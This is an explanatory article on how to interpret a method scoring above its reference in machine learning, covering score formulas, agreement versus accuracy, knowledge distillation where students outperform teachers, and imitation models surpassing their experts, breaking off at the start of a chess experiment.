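# What it means when a method outperforms the reference it was meant to imitate

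## How a method is scored against a reference

In machine learning, researchers often score a new method by comparing it with an existing reference, which could be another model, a person, a program, a dataset, or a list of answers. They mostly expect the method to score slightly below the reference. Sometimes it scores higher, and that result needs an explanation because it can have several quite different causes.

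Suppose engineers train a small model, the student, to give the same answers as another model, the teacher. They train it only on the teacher's answers, not on the correct answers. On a test of 1,000 questions, the teacher gets 80% right and the student gets 82%.

Results like this do occur. The procedure is called knowledge distillation, and Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, saw students outscore their teachers when they trained image classifiers this way. They point out that this is odd, because a student that copied its teacher perfectly would get exactly the teacher's score, so it can only score higher by copying imperfectly. The two extra points come from questions on which the student failed to match its teacher.

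Training adjusts the numbers inside a model, step by step, until its outputs on example data come close to the desired ones. The test set is a batch of examples that developers keep out of training and use only for scoring. A random seed is the number that fixes the chance elements of a run, such as the starting values and the order of the examples, so two runs that differ only in the seed give slightly different models. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model a bit further, usually on a smaller and more specialised dataset. A model that answers questions usually computes a probability distribution over answers, which is a set of numbers, one for each possible answer, that add up to 1. The answer with the highest number counts as the model's choice.

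### Four roles of a reference

What it means to beat a reference depends on whether the reference serves as a target, a baseline, a ceiling or a proxy for quality.

When the reference is a target, the method should match it, and a deviation in either direction is an error. Engineers who compress a language model, for instance by quantization (storing its internal numbers with fewer bits), want to replace the original without users noticing. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) say the goal is to produce a drop-in replacement, "not necessarily to create a more capable model". If the compressed model beats the original on some test, its behaviour has changed, which is a defect even if the change helps. In machine unlearning, the target is usually a model retrained from scratch without the unwanted data.

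A baseline is a reference that the method has to beat. Meteorologists judge a forecast by whether it does better than a plain average of past weather. A forecast that does is a success, and how big a success depends on how good the baseline was.

A ceiling is what people take to be the best score attainable in the setting. If they are right, no method can really be better, and a method that keeps scoring higher is a sign that somebody misjudged the ceiling. Neuroscience has a good example. Researchers there test how well a model's internal activity predicts recordings from the brains of people who look at the same pictures or film, and they report the correlation. The recordings contain noise that no model could predict, so the correlation has an upper limit, the noise ceiling. For a recording averaged over n repetitions it is

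ceiling = √( signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance / n) )

With equal amounts of signal and noise, the ceiling is 0.71 for a single recording and 0.89 for an average of four. Nobody knows the noise-free signal, so researchers have to estimate the ceiling from the recordings. In *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026) worked out the values that common estimators converge to and found them too low in various settings, particularly when the repetitions come from different people, whose brains express the same signal differently. One popular estimator predicts each person's recording from everyone else's and extrapolates to an unlimited number of people. Maier and colleagues suggest that its low estimates may be why papers often report models above the ceiling.

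In other cases, the "ceiling" is only a second trained model that had better data, so another method can outperform it. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) uses such a ceiling for reward models, which developers train on human preferences to score outputs in place of a person. Its best method learned from a weaker model's labels, yet scored on average 0.11 points higher than the reward model trained on the correct labels.

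Often the quality that matters is hard or impossible to measure, so something measurable is used as a proxy. AlpacaEval, an automatic test for chatbots, uses a language model as judge. The judge compares a chatbot's replies to 805 instructions with those of a fixed reference model and estimates which a person would prefer. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) tested the reference model against itself. Its win rate against its own ordinary replies was 64.3% when it was told to answer in as much detail as possible, and 22.9% when it was told to be concise. The longer replies may really have been better, but showing that would require a measure that doesn't depend on the judge or the reference.

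One reference can play several of these roles. If the engineers with the 82% student wanted a cheap replacement for the teacher, the teacher was a target, and the student's departures from it are errors. If they wanted an accurate small model and used the teacher only because they had no correct answers to train on, the teacher was a baseline, and outperforming it is a success.

### The common forms of score

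In the formulas below, M is the method's result on a test, R is the reference's result, and F is a floor, such as the result of random guessing.

| Score | Formula | The reference itself scores | Can a method score higher? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | M − R | 0 | Yes |
| Ratio | M / R | 1, or 100% | Yes; for accuracies up to 1/R |
| Share of a gap closed | (M − F) / (R − F) | 1, or 100% | Yes |
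| Win rate | average probability that a judge prefers the method's output | 50% | Yes, up to 100% |
| Distance | for example, the share of answers that differ | 0 | No, 0 is the best possible |

The difference is the simplest of these, and for the puzzle's student it is +2 points. Work on compression often uses a ratio, called "recovery". *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?* (2024) reports that quantized versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 models recover about 99% of the original's average score. But a ratio makes weak methods look better than they are. Random guessing scores 25% on a test with four options per question, which counts as 31% recovery if the reference scores 80%. The same paper notes that recovery figures become unreliable when scores are close to guessing level.

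Subtracting a floor from both the method's score and the reference's removes the credit a method would get for guessing. Several fields have separately arrived at the resulting fraction, (method − floor) / (reference − floor). For Atari video games it is the human-normalized score, with random play at 0 and a human tester at 1. In research on strong models that learn from weak supervisors it is the performance gap recovered (PGR), with the supervisor as the floor and a presumed ceiling as the reference. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) notes that PGR usually lies between 0 and 1, but the formula allows values outside that range. In one experiment in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025), the weak model got 11.4%, the "ceiling" 19.6% and the student 21.8%, which gives (21.8 − 11.4) / (19.6 − 11.4), or 127%. The percentage looks large because the gap between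 the weak model and the ceiling was only 8.2 points, so the student's 2.2-point lead over the ceiling added 27%.

Flaws in the reference also limit what a score above 1 can show. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) gives the usual reading of the Atari score, that values above 1 suggest superhuman ability. *GDI* (2021) had already called this claim misleading because the human baseline is far below the best human players. The objection seems right, because such a score shows only that the program beat the testers who set the baseline.

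Some papers write the fraction in a way that can mislead. *Recover-LoRA for Aggressive Quantization* (2026) measures how far extra training brings a quantized model back towards its teacher, and divides by the absolute value of the initial gap between them. This makes the teacher a target if the quantized model starts below it but a baseline if the model starts above it, so a full return to the teacher's level scores 100% in the first case and −100% in the second.

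A 50% win rate means that a method equals its reference only if each tie counts as half a win. In AlpacaEval, a reference compared with itself gets 50%, and swapping the two sides turns a 60% win rate into 40%. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes a benchmark with human judges called GDPval, which has 1,320 work tasks from 44 occupations. Experts compare a model's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and record a win, tie or loss. The public leaderboard gives one figure for wins and another for wins plus ties. A model that tied every comparison would get 0% on the first and 100% on the second.

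Distances come in a coarse and a fine kind. The coarse kind compares only final answers, and people often report it the other way up, as agreement: the share of questions on which method and reference choose the same answer. The fine kind compares whole probability distributions. Its standard form is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the reference gives answer i the probability p(i) and the method gives it q(i), then

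KL = Σ p(i) · log( p(i) / q(i) )

summed over all answers, which is 0 only when the two distributions are identical. Both kinds measure fidelity, how closely the outputs match, whether or not they are correct.

Even the reference may not score perfectly against itself. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes work on compressed models in which restarting the software, or processing the questions in different batches, changed some answers, so the researchers counted only the changes beyond that amount. The range of results from repeated runs of the reference is the noise band, and a deviation within it needs no further explanation.

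### Why agreement cannot show an improvement

Suppose a model is scored by how often it agrees with a teacher that is right 80% of the time. A model that is always right would score 80%, while an exact copy of the teacher, including its mistakes, would score 100%. Wherever the teacher is wrong, a correct answer counts as an error.

KL divergence has the same limit, and it can even rank a worse student above a better one. Suppose a question has two options, and the teacher gives the right one a probability of 0.7. A student that gives it 0.9 has improved on the teacher, and its KL divergence from the teacher is 0.15 (with natural logarithms). A student that gives it 0.5 is worse than the teacher, but its divergence is only 0.08, so it counts as the more faithful of the two.

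Medicine has long had this problem, because doctors validate a new diagnostic test against an existing "gold standard" that is itself fallible. *Addressing the need for economic modelling* warns that when the new test is right and the old one is wrong, the study can record the correct diagnosis as a false one. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* concludes that, in general, comparison with an imperfect reference limits a test's measured accuracy to that of the reference. This is a serious problem if the new device is meant to be better than the reference, but not if it is only meant to be cheaper. *Conceptual, Regulatory and Strategic Imperatives*, on brain-wave markers for developmental disabilities, mentions an "oft repeated hope" that a new marker can do better than the noisy clinical rating against which researchers validate it. It suggests that the hope may be justified once a marker has proved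 itself across many contexts, disorders and therapies, which is evidence from outside the comparison.

High agreement is also weak evidence of copying, because accurate models agree wherever they are both right. Stanton and colleagues imagine three independently trained models with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The 55% and 95% models can agree on at most 60% of cases, since they can both be right on at most 55% and both wrong on at most 5%. The 75% and 95% models must agree on at least 70%, even though neither copied the other, because their errors together cover at most 30% of cases.

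Agreement is still useful, and it often rises and falls with accuracy. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found a strong positive correlation between a student's fidelity and its improvement when training data were scarce. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak one for language models on reasoning tasks. But researchers need correct answers as well as agreement scores to establish such a correlation.

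### Counting the disagreements

With correct answers available, the comparison reduces to simple bookkeeping. Sort the test questions by who got them right, and write both accuracies as sums of shares:

accuracy of the method = both right + only the method right

accuracy of the reference = both right + only the reference right

Subtract one line from the other and "both right" drops out:

**accuracy difference = only the method right − only the reference right**

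This holds exactly for any two methods on any test where each answer is either right or wrong. In the puzzle, the teacher gets 800 of the 1,000 questions right. The student and teacher give different answers to 100 questions. Of those, only the student is right on 45, only the teacher is right on 25, and neither is right on 30.

| | Teacher right | Teacher wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Student right | 775 | 45 |
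| Student wrong | 25 | 155 |

The student gets 800 + 45 − 25 = 820 right, which is the 82% given in the opening, and it agrees with the teacher 90% of the time. If the 45 and the 25 were swapped, the student would get 780 right, but the agreement would still be 90%. With 100 disagreements, the student could get anywhere from 700 right, if only the teacher is right in every disagreement, to 900, if only the student is.

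Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, write the same identity in terms of volume, the number of questions on which exactly one of the method and the reference is right (here 70), and direction, the fraction of those that the method gets right (here 45/70). They then tested whether KL divergence tracks volume or direction, using 28 compressed versions of one open language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and 41 of another, Devstral-Small-2-24B. Across all versions, a larger divergence from the original went with lower benchmark scores, with rank correlations of −0.72 and −0.86. Among the 17 and 16 versions closest to the original, the ones a user would seriously choose between, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24, neither distinguishable from zero. Among these, divergence still tracked volume (0.94 and 0.55) but was only weakly related to direction. With groups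 this small, the study could have missed a modest correlation, but the result is what one would expect from the identity.

The two terms of the identity can also both be large and cancel. Dutta and colleagues compressed a range of models and found accuracies within about 2 points of the originals, while up to 13.6% of answers had flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The flips can balance because a model's wrong answers tend to be near ties, which makes them easier to change. This offsets the fact that most answers were right to begin with and that a wrong answer has only one correct option to change to. For the largest Llama 2 chat model on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the average gap in probability between first and second choice was 0.758 when the model was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. After one 4-bit compression, 13.2% of the wrong answers changed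 and only 5.0% of the right ones. A slightly damaged copy can therefore score a little above its original even though nothing was done to improve it.

Whether a lead like the student's could be luck depends only on the questions that exactly one side got right. The usual check is McNemar's test. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses the statistic (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c), where b and c are the numbers of questions that each side alone got right. For 45 and 25 it is 361/70, about 5.2, and two equally good models would show a gap at least that large roughly 2% of the time. A much smaller test can provide nearly as strong evidence if the disagreements are lopsided. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) works through a case with 20 tasks, of which a new method fixes 8 and breaks 1. By an exact version of the test, two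 equally good methods would split at least that unevenly about 4% of the time. Both calculations account only for luck in the choice of questions, and a student trained from another random seed might have had 45 and 40.

For some purposes, the net figure is the wrong measure. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), which is about replacing an old model with a new one, uses the term "negative flips" for cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. The student's negative flip rate is 2.5%, and its 45 gains elsewhere don't help a user who relied on one of those 25 answers.

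All of this assumes that the correct answers are known, and in medicine they are not. White, Langendam and colleagues, in *When and how to replace a new reference standard for medical tests*, screened 5,396 studies for methods of replacing an imperfect standard, included 13, and concluded that formal guidance still needs to be written. The identity does reduce the number of cases to check. Glasziou, Irwig and Deeks (2008), in *When Should a New Test Become the Current Reference Standard?*, advise settling the cases where the old and new tests disagree with a "fair umpire", which is further evidence, such as how patients respond to treatment, that may be imperfect but must not favour either test. For the student and its teacher, an umpire would have to check 100 of the 1,000 questions.

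## Students that beat their teachers in distillation

An image classifier computes a probability for every possible class. In ordinary training it learns to match a label for each picture, such as "cat", while in distillation it learns to match the probabilities that the teacher computed for that picture. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a picture labelled "cat" to which a teacher assigns probabilities of 0.72 for cat, 0.20 for fox, 0.06 for dog and 0.02 for rabbit. The student can learn from these probabilities that the animal looks more like a fox than like a rabbit, which the label leaves out.

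### How distillation works

Developers first run the teacher on every training example and keep its scores. They usually soften the probabilities by dividing each score by a number called the temperature, τ, before the conversion:

p(k) = exp( z(k) / τ ) / Σ exp( z(j) / τ )

Here z(k) is the score for class k, and the sum runs over all classes. A temperature of 1 gives the ordinary probabilities. At a temperature of 2, the four probabilities in the example become 0.50, 0.27, 0.15 and 0.08. Their order stays the same, but the unlikely classes have more influence on training.

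The student then trains to reduce a loss, a number that is large when its outputs are far from the desired ones. Stanton and colleagues write the usual loss as a mixture of two parts:

loss = α · [ −log q(correct class) ] + (1 − α) · τ² · [ −Σ p(k) · log q(k) ]

The student's probabilities are q. In the second bracket they are softened at the same temperature as the teacher's. The first part pulls the student towards the correct label, the second pulls it towards the teacher, and α sets the balance. The factor τ² stops the second part from shrinking as the temperature rises. With α = 0 the student learns from the teacher alone, and its loss is lowest when its probabilities equal the teacher's.

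### Born-again networks

Distillation began as a way to compress a large model, or a group of models, into a small one. In *Born-Again Neural Networks* (2018), Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues tried it without compression, giving the student the same design as the teacher, starting it from fresh random values, and training it on the same pictures. The table gives the percentage of errors for four network designs on CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The students in the table learned only from the teacher's outputs. The last column is a repeat with another random seed.

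| Network | Teacher | Student | Student, other seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-112-33 | 18.25 | 16.95 | 17.61 |
| DenseNet-90-60 | 17.69 | 16.69 | 16.62 |
| DenseNet-80-80 | 17.16 | 16.36 | 16.26 |
| DenseNet-80-120 | 16.87 | 16.00 | 16.13 |

All eight students beat their teachers, by 0.64 to 1.30 points. But in the first row, changing only the seed moved the student's error by 0.66 points, half of the larger gain. Each teacher has only one figure, so a teacher that scored badly by chance could explain part of any single gap, though this would rarely happen in all four rows.

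Other results were less uniform. On CIFAR-10, an easier task with ten classes, three of eight students did slightly worse than their teachers. Two language models beat their teachers, but only when they trained on the correct words as well as on the teacher's outputs. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word, was 76.97 for one student and 80.05 for its teacher, and 68.56 for the other student and 71.87 for its teacher.

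Information about which classes look alike accounts for only part of the students' gain. Furlanello and colleagues tested this by shuffling the teacher's probabilities among all classes except its first choice, so that "rabbit" might receive the 0.20 that belonged to "fox". Students trained on the shuffled probabilities did worse than the students in the third column of the table, but they still beat all four teachers, with errors of 17.84, 17.43, 16.84 and 16.34%.

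Label smoothing, which softens labels without a teacher, cannot fully explain the gains from distillation. It takes a little probability from the correct class and spreads it evenly over the others. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* compared both methods with training on plain labels. On all of CIFAR-100, smoothing added 0.5 points of accuracy and distillation added 2.1. With a tenth of the training images, smoothing added 0.4 points and distillation added 25.5.

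### Why the students fail to copy

A student with the same design as its teacher could match it perfectly by learning the same weights. Stanton and colleagues investigated why this doesn't happen. They set α to 0 to keep the correct labels out of training, and measured agreement and average KL divergence between student and teacher on test pictures. Any two accurate models agree to some extent, so as a control they trained other students the same way on an unrelated teacher. These students often agreed with the first teacher nearly as much as its own student did.

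In an easy case, the student copied its teacher almost exactly. The teacher was a small network trained to read handwritten digits from only 200 examples, and it got about 85% right. The student was trained on the teacher's outputs for tens of thousands of other images, and it then agreed with the teacher on more than 99% of test images. It was no more accurate than the teacher, apart from variation between runs.

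With a larger network, ResNet-56, on CIFAR-100, the student agreed with its teacher less than 80% of the time, even after the researchers added 50,000 synthetic images to the training data. With few added images, the student was more accurate than its teacher. As they added more, it agreed with the teacher more often and its accuracy fell towards the teacher's. This is the clearest sign that the student's lead came from its failure to copy the teacher.

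A lack of capacity could not explain the failure, since the student was as large as the teacher. The failure also occurred with another network design, with a larger set of photographs and with film reviews. To test whether the student had seen too few examples to learn the teacher's behaviour accurately, the researchers varied the training pictures by flipping, rotating, recolouring or blending them. In tests with a stronger teacher, the best of these methods reached 86% agreement, compared with 84.5% for simple crops and flips at the same temperature.

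That left the training process, and the student did not match the teacher even on the pictures it trained on. With a smaller network, ResNet-20, agreement on the training pictures was 79% after 300 passes through the data and only 83% after 5,000. Another training algorithm did worse. Finally, they started the student from a blend of random weights and the teacher's finished weights. With up to 25% of the teacher in the blend, the student still settled on a poor solution, but at 37.5%, agreement jumped to nearly 100%. The student could therefore represent a near-perfect copy of the teacher, but training from a random start didn't find it, and starting from the teacher's own initial weights made no difference.

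When the teacher was an ensemble of three ResNet-56 networks, with their predictions averaged, and the student was a single ResNet-56, higher fidelity instead went with slightly higher accuracy. The identity from the previous section may explain why. An ensemble is clearly more accurate than a single network, so the ensemble is usually right when the two disagree, and removing disagreements tends to help the student. Disagreements between two networks of the same design are more evenly split, so removing them also removes the cases in which the student had improved on its teacher.

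Even when the teachers were ensembles, students that agreed with them more were not always more accurate. In one experiment, the teachers were trained on half of CIFAR-100. Students that learned from the teachers' outputs on that same half were more accurate than students that learned from their outputs on the other half, but agreed with the teachers less.

### Why a deviation can help

A failure to copy could just as well make a student worse, so these results need an explanation for why the deviations tend to help. Researchers have proposed several compatible explanations.

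The first reason is that a teacher's probabilities are a steadier signal than labels. Suppose 70% of blurry pictures of a certain kind show cats and 30% show foxes. Each label says either "cat" or "fox", so training pulls the student one way and then the other. A teacher that has learned the proportion gives 0.7 every time, which removes the label's variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Fang and colleagues credit Menon and colleagues (2021) with analysing this as a trade-off between variance and errors in the teacher's probabilities. A teacher whose probabilities are somewhat wrong can still help if it removes enough variance. The best teacher is the one whose probabilities come closest to the true proportions, which may not be the one that classifies the most pictures correctly.

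A steadier signal may not lead to a better final model. Xie, Schmidt and Duchi (2026), in *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation*, studied generalised linear models, a family that includes linear and logistic regression. They proved that a student trained on a teacher's outputs and one trained on labels converge to the same solution. The distilled student has less random error during training, and this advantage grows with the variance of the labels. They also trained GPT-2 small language models, and the distilled ones reached a given loss in fewer steps, with the largest reduction on text whose next word is hard to predict. They conclude that distillation speeds up training but does not improve the final model.

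This is a serious objection to claims that distillation produces better models, because many experiments compare students after a fixed amount of training, when the distilled student may just be further along. But the proofs concern much simpler models than a DenseNet. They also assume the teacher has access to inputs the student lacks, so they don't cover a student that outperforms a teacher with the same architecture.

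#### Stronger regularisation

Regularisation is anything in training that favours simple solutions, so that the model doesn't fit the noise in its data. Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, showed that a model retrained on its own predictions becomes more strongly regularised each time. They studied a kind of curve fitting in which the labels can be split into separate patterns. Each pattern has a number d, which is large for patterns that the model fits easily, and the fit shrinks the pattern's coefficient by the factor

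d / (c + d)

where c is the strength of the regularisation. A student that trains on the teacher's predictions applies the shrinkage again to numbers that have already shrunk.

This example has two patterns, with c kept at 1. The first is real, with a true size of 10 and d = 9, so each round multiplies it by 0.9. The second is noise, with a true size of 0, a size of 4 in the labels and d = 1, so each round halves it. The last column is the sum of the squared distances from the true sizes.

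| | Real pattern | Noise | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 10 | 4 | 16 |
| Teacher | 9 | 2 | 5 |
| First student | 8.1 | 1 | 4.61 |
| Second student | 7.29 | 0.5 | 7.59 |

The first student beats its teacher without any new information because it loses more noise than real pattern. The second student has little noise left to lose and does worse than both the teacher and the first student. In the setting that Mobahi and colleagues analyse, each round sets a new c so that the training error equals a fixed tolerance. After enough rounds, the targets are so small that predicting zero everywhere satisfies the tolerance, and the model collapses. They also found that a few rounds can help neural networks but further rounds hurt.

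The example also shows that the student's gain may reflect a flaw in the teacher more than a benefit specific to distillation. If the teacher had used c = 1.4 from the start, its squared error would have been 4.59, slightly better than the first student's. The teacher had too little regularisation, and distillation happened to add more.

The number of rounds that help varies in practice. Over three generations of born-again networks, DenseNet-90-60 had errors of 16.62, 16.44 and 16.72%, while DenseNet-80-80 had errors of 16.26, 16.30 and 15.50%. A change of seed can affect the error enough that the rise in DenseNet-90-60's third generation is not evidence of a turning point.

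#### Exaggerated confidence

If regularisation is at work, the student's deviations should follow a pattern. In *On student-teacher deviations in distillation*, Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues (2023) looked for one by plotting, for each example, the student's probability for the teacher's top class against the teacher's own probability for it. In most of more than 25 settings, the student exaggerated the teacher's confidence levels. With images, the student tended to have even lower confidence on examples where the teacher's confidence was low, while with text it often had even higher confidence on examples where the teacher's was high. This happened when both models had the same design, and often even on the training examples. The exceptions were mainly language models whose student and teacher had different designs.

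They trace the exaggeration to gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that adjusts a model's weights, which fits the strong patterns in the data first. In linear regression, a pattern of strength λ has reached the fraction 1 − e^(−λt) of its final size after training time t. A student trained on the teacher's outputs reaches only a fraction of what the teacher learned, so the two fractions multiply. Suppose the patterns have strengths of 1 and 0.1 and both models train for a time of 2. The teacher reaches 86% of the strong pattern and 18% of the weak one, while the student reaches 75% and 3%. When the teacher was at 75% of the strong pattern, it had reached 13% of the weak one, so the student isn't just a less trained version of its teacher.

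Nagarajan and colleagues prove this tilt towards strong patterns for linear regression, observe it in small neural networks, and argue from experiments that it causes both the exaggerated confidence and the gain in accuracy. The proof is solid, but extending it to large networks relies on the experiments. As in the argument about regularisation, neglecting weak patterns helps if they are mostly noise, but does harm if they contain real information, such as the features of a rare class.

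### When fidelity and accuracy rise together

Copying a teacher more closely can still help a student that is far below it. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, which found the strong correlation between fidelity and improvement mentioned earlier, measured improvement against a network trained on the same pictures with plain labels. With a tenth of CIFAR-100, that network got 35.4% right and the distilled student got 60.8%. The same design trained on labels for the whole dataset got 74.4%. The student was therefore still far below a teacher that had all the data and had much to gain from closer copying, like the single network with an ensemble as its teacher. When students had more data than their teacher, they slightly outperformed it, and plain labels then worked better than distillation.

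Copying can bring a student up towards its teacher's level, but the student has to deviate to surpass it. Among students that are mostly below their teachers, closer copying will therefore correlate with better performance. This doesn't conflict with what Stanton and colleagues saw in students that had overtaken their teachers.

A student language model can reach the teacher's answer through different reasoning. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* tested students with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on 19 tasks. In mathematics, distillation improved the smallest Qwen model by 10.4% over ordinary fine-tuning, but the 7-billion-parameter one by only 0.2%. The researchers also compared the wording of the students' written steps with the teacher's to measure whether the reasoning carried over. Distillation made the wording more similar, but on six sets of mathematics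 problems, the correlation between this similarity and the students' performance was between −0.25 and 0.01, and none of the values was distinguishable from zero. The correlation between performance and agreement with the teacher on final answers was negative on all six sets, clearly so on two.

The students still depended heavily on their teachers' outputs, even though closer imitation of a teacher's reasoning did not predict better results. When the researchers added heavy noise to the teacher's scores, one student's accuracy fell from 56% to 6%. Similar wording is a crude measure of similar reasoning. A second measure, based on sentence meaning, gave almost the same ranking, but neither checks whether the steps follow the same logic. These gains, too, are over fine-tuned models of the same size, so they don't show that a student beat its teacher.

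### How far a student has to depart

Li and He (2026), in *On the Generalization of Knowledge Distillation*, derive a minimum for the departure. They work with the generalisation gap, which is the average loss on new data minus the average loss on the training data. A large gap means that the model has fitted peculiarities of its training set. Under a condition on how the teacher's gap varies between training runs, they prove that

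student's gap ≥ c · teacher's gap − K / η

where c (at most 1) and η are constants from that condition. K is a KL divergence between two whole training procedures. It compares how likely each combination of training labels and finished model is under distillation and under the teacher's own training.

Suppose c is 0.8, η is 10 and the teacher's gap is 0.20. A student can then have a gap of 0.06 only if K is at least 10 × (0.16 − 0.06) = 1. For a gap of 0.16 or more, the formula requires no divergence. A student that generalises much better than a teacher with a large gap must therefore come from a noticeably different process.

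A large K permits a small gap but doesn't guarantee one. A small gap also doesn't imply high accuracy, because a model that does equally badly on old and new data has a gap of zero. In addition, the student's training loss measures error against the teacher's labels rather than the correct ones. Li and He report no experiments and leave tests on large benchmarks to future work, so nobody yet knows how close real students come to the minimum.

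### When the gain is real, and what it costs

A student has really become more accurate than its teacher if it gets more correct answers on new examples and the lead is larger than a change of seed would produce. Whether distillation deserves the credit is a separate matter, and a student of the same design trained on plain labels can settle it. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* has a telling set of cases. Its teachers were networks trained on a large general collection of photographs, of which the researchers had retrained only the last layer for the new task. On three of six tasks, the students beat these teachers:

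| Accuracy, % | Teacher | Distilled student | Student trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 45.2 | 54.7 | 53.4 |
| Cars | 55.0 | 73.8 | 70.2 |
| Food | 70.8 | 75.1 | 81.8 |

On all three tasks, a student that never had a teacher beat the teacher as well. For cars, distillation added 3.6 points to that. For food, it cost 6.7 points, although the distilled student was still ahead of its teacher. These teachers were weak baselines, and a lead over them is easy to get. (Students that are stronger than their supervisors by design are a research field of their own.)

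A student that beats its teacher can still lose the teacher's uncertainty, which matters if the aim was a faithful copy. Developers of language models often sample a single reply from the teacher for each prompt and train the student on that. If the teacher would give one diagnosis 70% of the time and another 30%, the student sees only one of them. Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, found that the replies of a student trained in this way vary less than its teacher's, while students from separate runs differ considerably from one another. Someone who uses only one of these students sees too little uncertainty and can't tell that another run would have answered differently. Averaging over k replies per prompt reduces the noise in the training signal in proportion to 1/k. Training on the teacher's full probabilities avoids relying on a single reply,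 but it can still distort the teacher's uncertainty, as with the exaggerated confidence that Nagarajan and colleagues observed. Among students of ensembles, Stanton and colleagues found that the one with the highest fidelity was always the best calibrated, meaning that its probabilities best matched how often it was right, even when another student was more accurate.

It is harder for a student to beat its teacher on safety behaviour, because the teacher may already be close to perfect. Suppose a teacher refuses 990 of 1,000 dangerous requests in a test, and a student behaves differently from it on 50 of them. The student can correct at most the teacher's 10 failures, so at least 40 of the differences are new failures, and the student fails on 40 to 60 requests in total. The same student may well beat its teacher on general knowledge, where the teacher makes more mistakes for the student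 to correct. The experiments in this section measured accuracy, agreement and uncertainty, so they don't show how much safety behaviour real students lose. A developer can't assume the teacher's safety results hold for the student, and has to run the tests again.

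## Models that beat the experts or programs they imitate

A distilled student usually has one teacher, but a language model learns from text by millions of people, and a chess model can learn from the games of thousands of players. Such a model only learns to predict what those people would do next. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved that, under certain assumptions, this limits the model to being as good as the best of them. They also showed that a small change in how the model picks its answers can make it better than every expert in its data.

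### Why a perfect imitator cannot beat the best expert

Suppose k experts answer questions, and chance decides which of them answers each one. A model trains on the answers without knowing who gave them. With unlimited data, its loss is lowest when its probability for each answer is the average of the experts' probabilities:

model(answer) = (1/k) · Σ expert i(answer)

If the model draws its answers at random from these probabilities, the result is the same as picking an expert at random and giving that expert's answer. An expected score is a sum of probabilities multiplied by points, so averaging the probabilities also averages the scores:

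score of the model = (1/k) · Σ score of expert i ≤ score of the best expert

A model that imitates three experts who are right 60%, 70% and 80% of the time is right 70% of the time, the average of the three. It does better than the weakest expert, but a model like this can match the best expert only if all three are equally good.

The proof assumes that each expert is equally likely to answer any given question, and that the training data cover every question in the test. It also assumes that the model can represent any pattern of answers, learns only from the experts' answers, and samples its answers in proportion to its probabilities. Every mechanism in this section works by dropping one of these assumptions.

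### Majority voting at low temperature

The last assumption is the easiest to drop. Developers can apply a temperature when a model produces answers, as they do when softening a teacher's probabilities. At a temperature of 1, the model samples answers in proportion to their probabilities, and as the temperature approaches 0, it almost always gives the most probable answer. The model's probability for an answer reflects how many experts would give that answer, so choosing the most probable one amounts to taking a vote among the experts.

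Suppose 7 of 11 experts would choose option A and 4 would choose B. At a temperature of 1, the model picks A 64% of the time. At 0.1, the odds become (7/4)¹⁰, or about 269 to 1, and it picks A 99.6% of the time.

A vote helps if the experts make different mistakes. Let each of the 11 be right 60% of the time on questions with two options, independently of the others. The majority is right when at least 6 of them are:

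P(majority right) = Σ C(11, j) · 0.6^j · 0.4^(11−j), for j from 6 to 11, ≈ 0.75

The table compares this with other cases.

| Experts | Each is right | Errors | Model at temperature 1 | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 60% | independent | 60% | 75% |
| 101 | 60% | independent | 60% | 98% |
| 11 | 60% | identical | 60% | 60% |
| 11 | 40% | independent | 40% | 25% |

Voting improves on individual experts by cancelling their errors, so it gives no gain if they all make the same ones. If they are wrong more often than right, voting makes the result worse.

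With more than two options, the right answer can be the most probable one without having a majority. Suppose one expert plays the best chess move 40% of the time and one bad move 60% of the time, and a second expert does the same with a different bad move. Averaging the two gives the best move 40% and each bad move 30%. At low temperature the model always plays the best move, although both experts usually play a bad one. Zhang and colleagues prove that even a single expert can be enough if the expert's errors are random. The right answer is then the most probable one on every question, and a low temperature removes the errors.

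Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, simulated experts who wrote about a fictional world, each of whom knew a random 20% of the facts and was wrong about the rest. GPT-2, a small language model, was trained on texts by 100 of these experts and got more than 80% of the facts right at a temperature of 0. On a typical fact, about 20 experts give the right answer and the other 80 give many different wrong ones, so the right answer is the most common. At a temperature of 1, the model's accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert, as the theorem predicts.

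### The chess experiment

Zhang and colleagues then tried this with human chess players. They used games from Lichess, a website that hosted about a billion games between January and October 2023. They trained models with 50 million parameters to continue the written record of a game, one character at a time. One model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. The models had no board, no rules and no information about the players' ratings.

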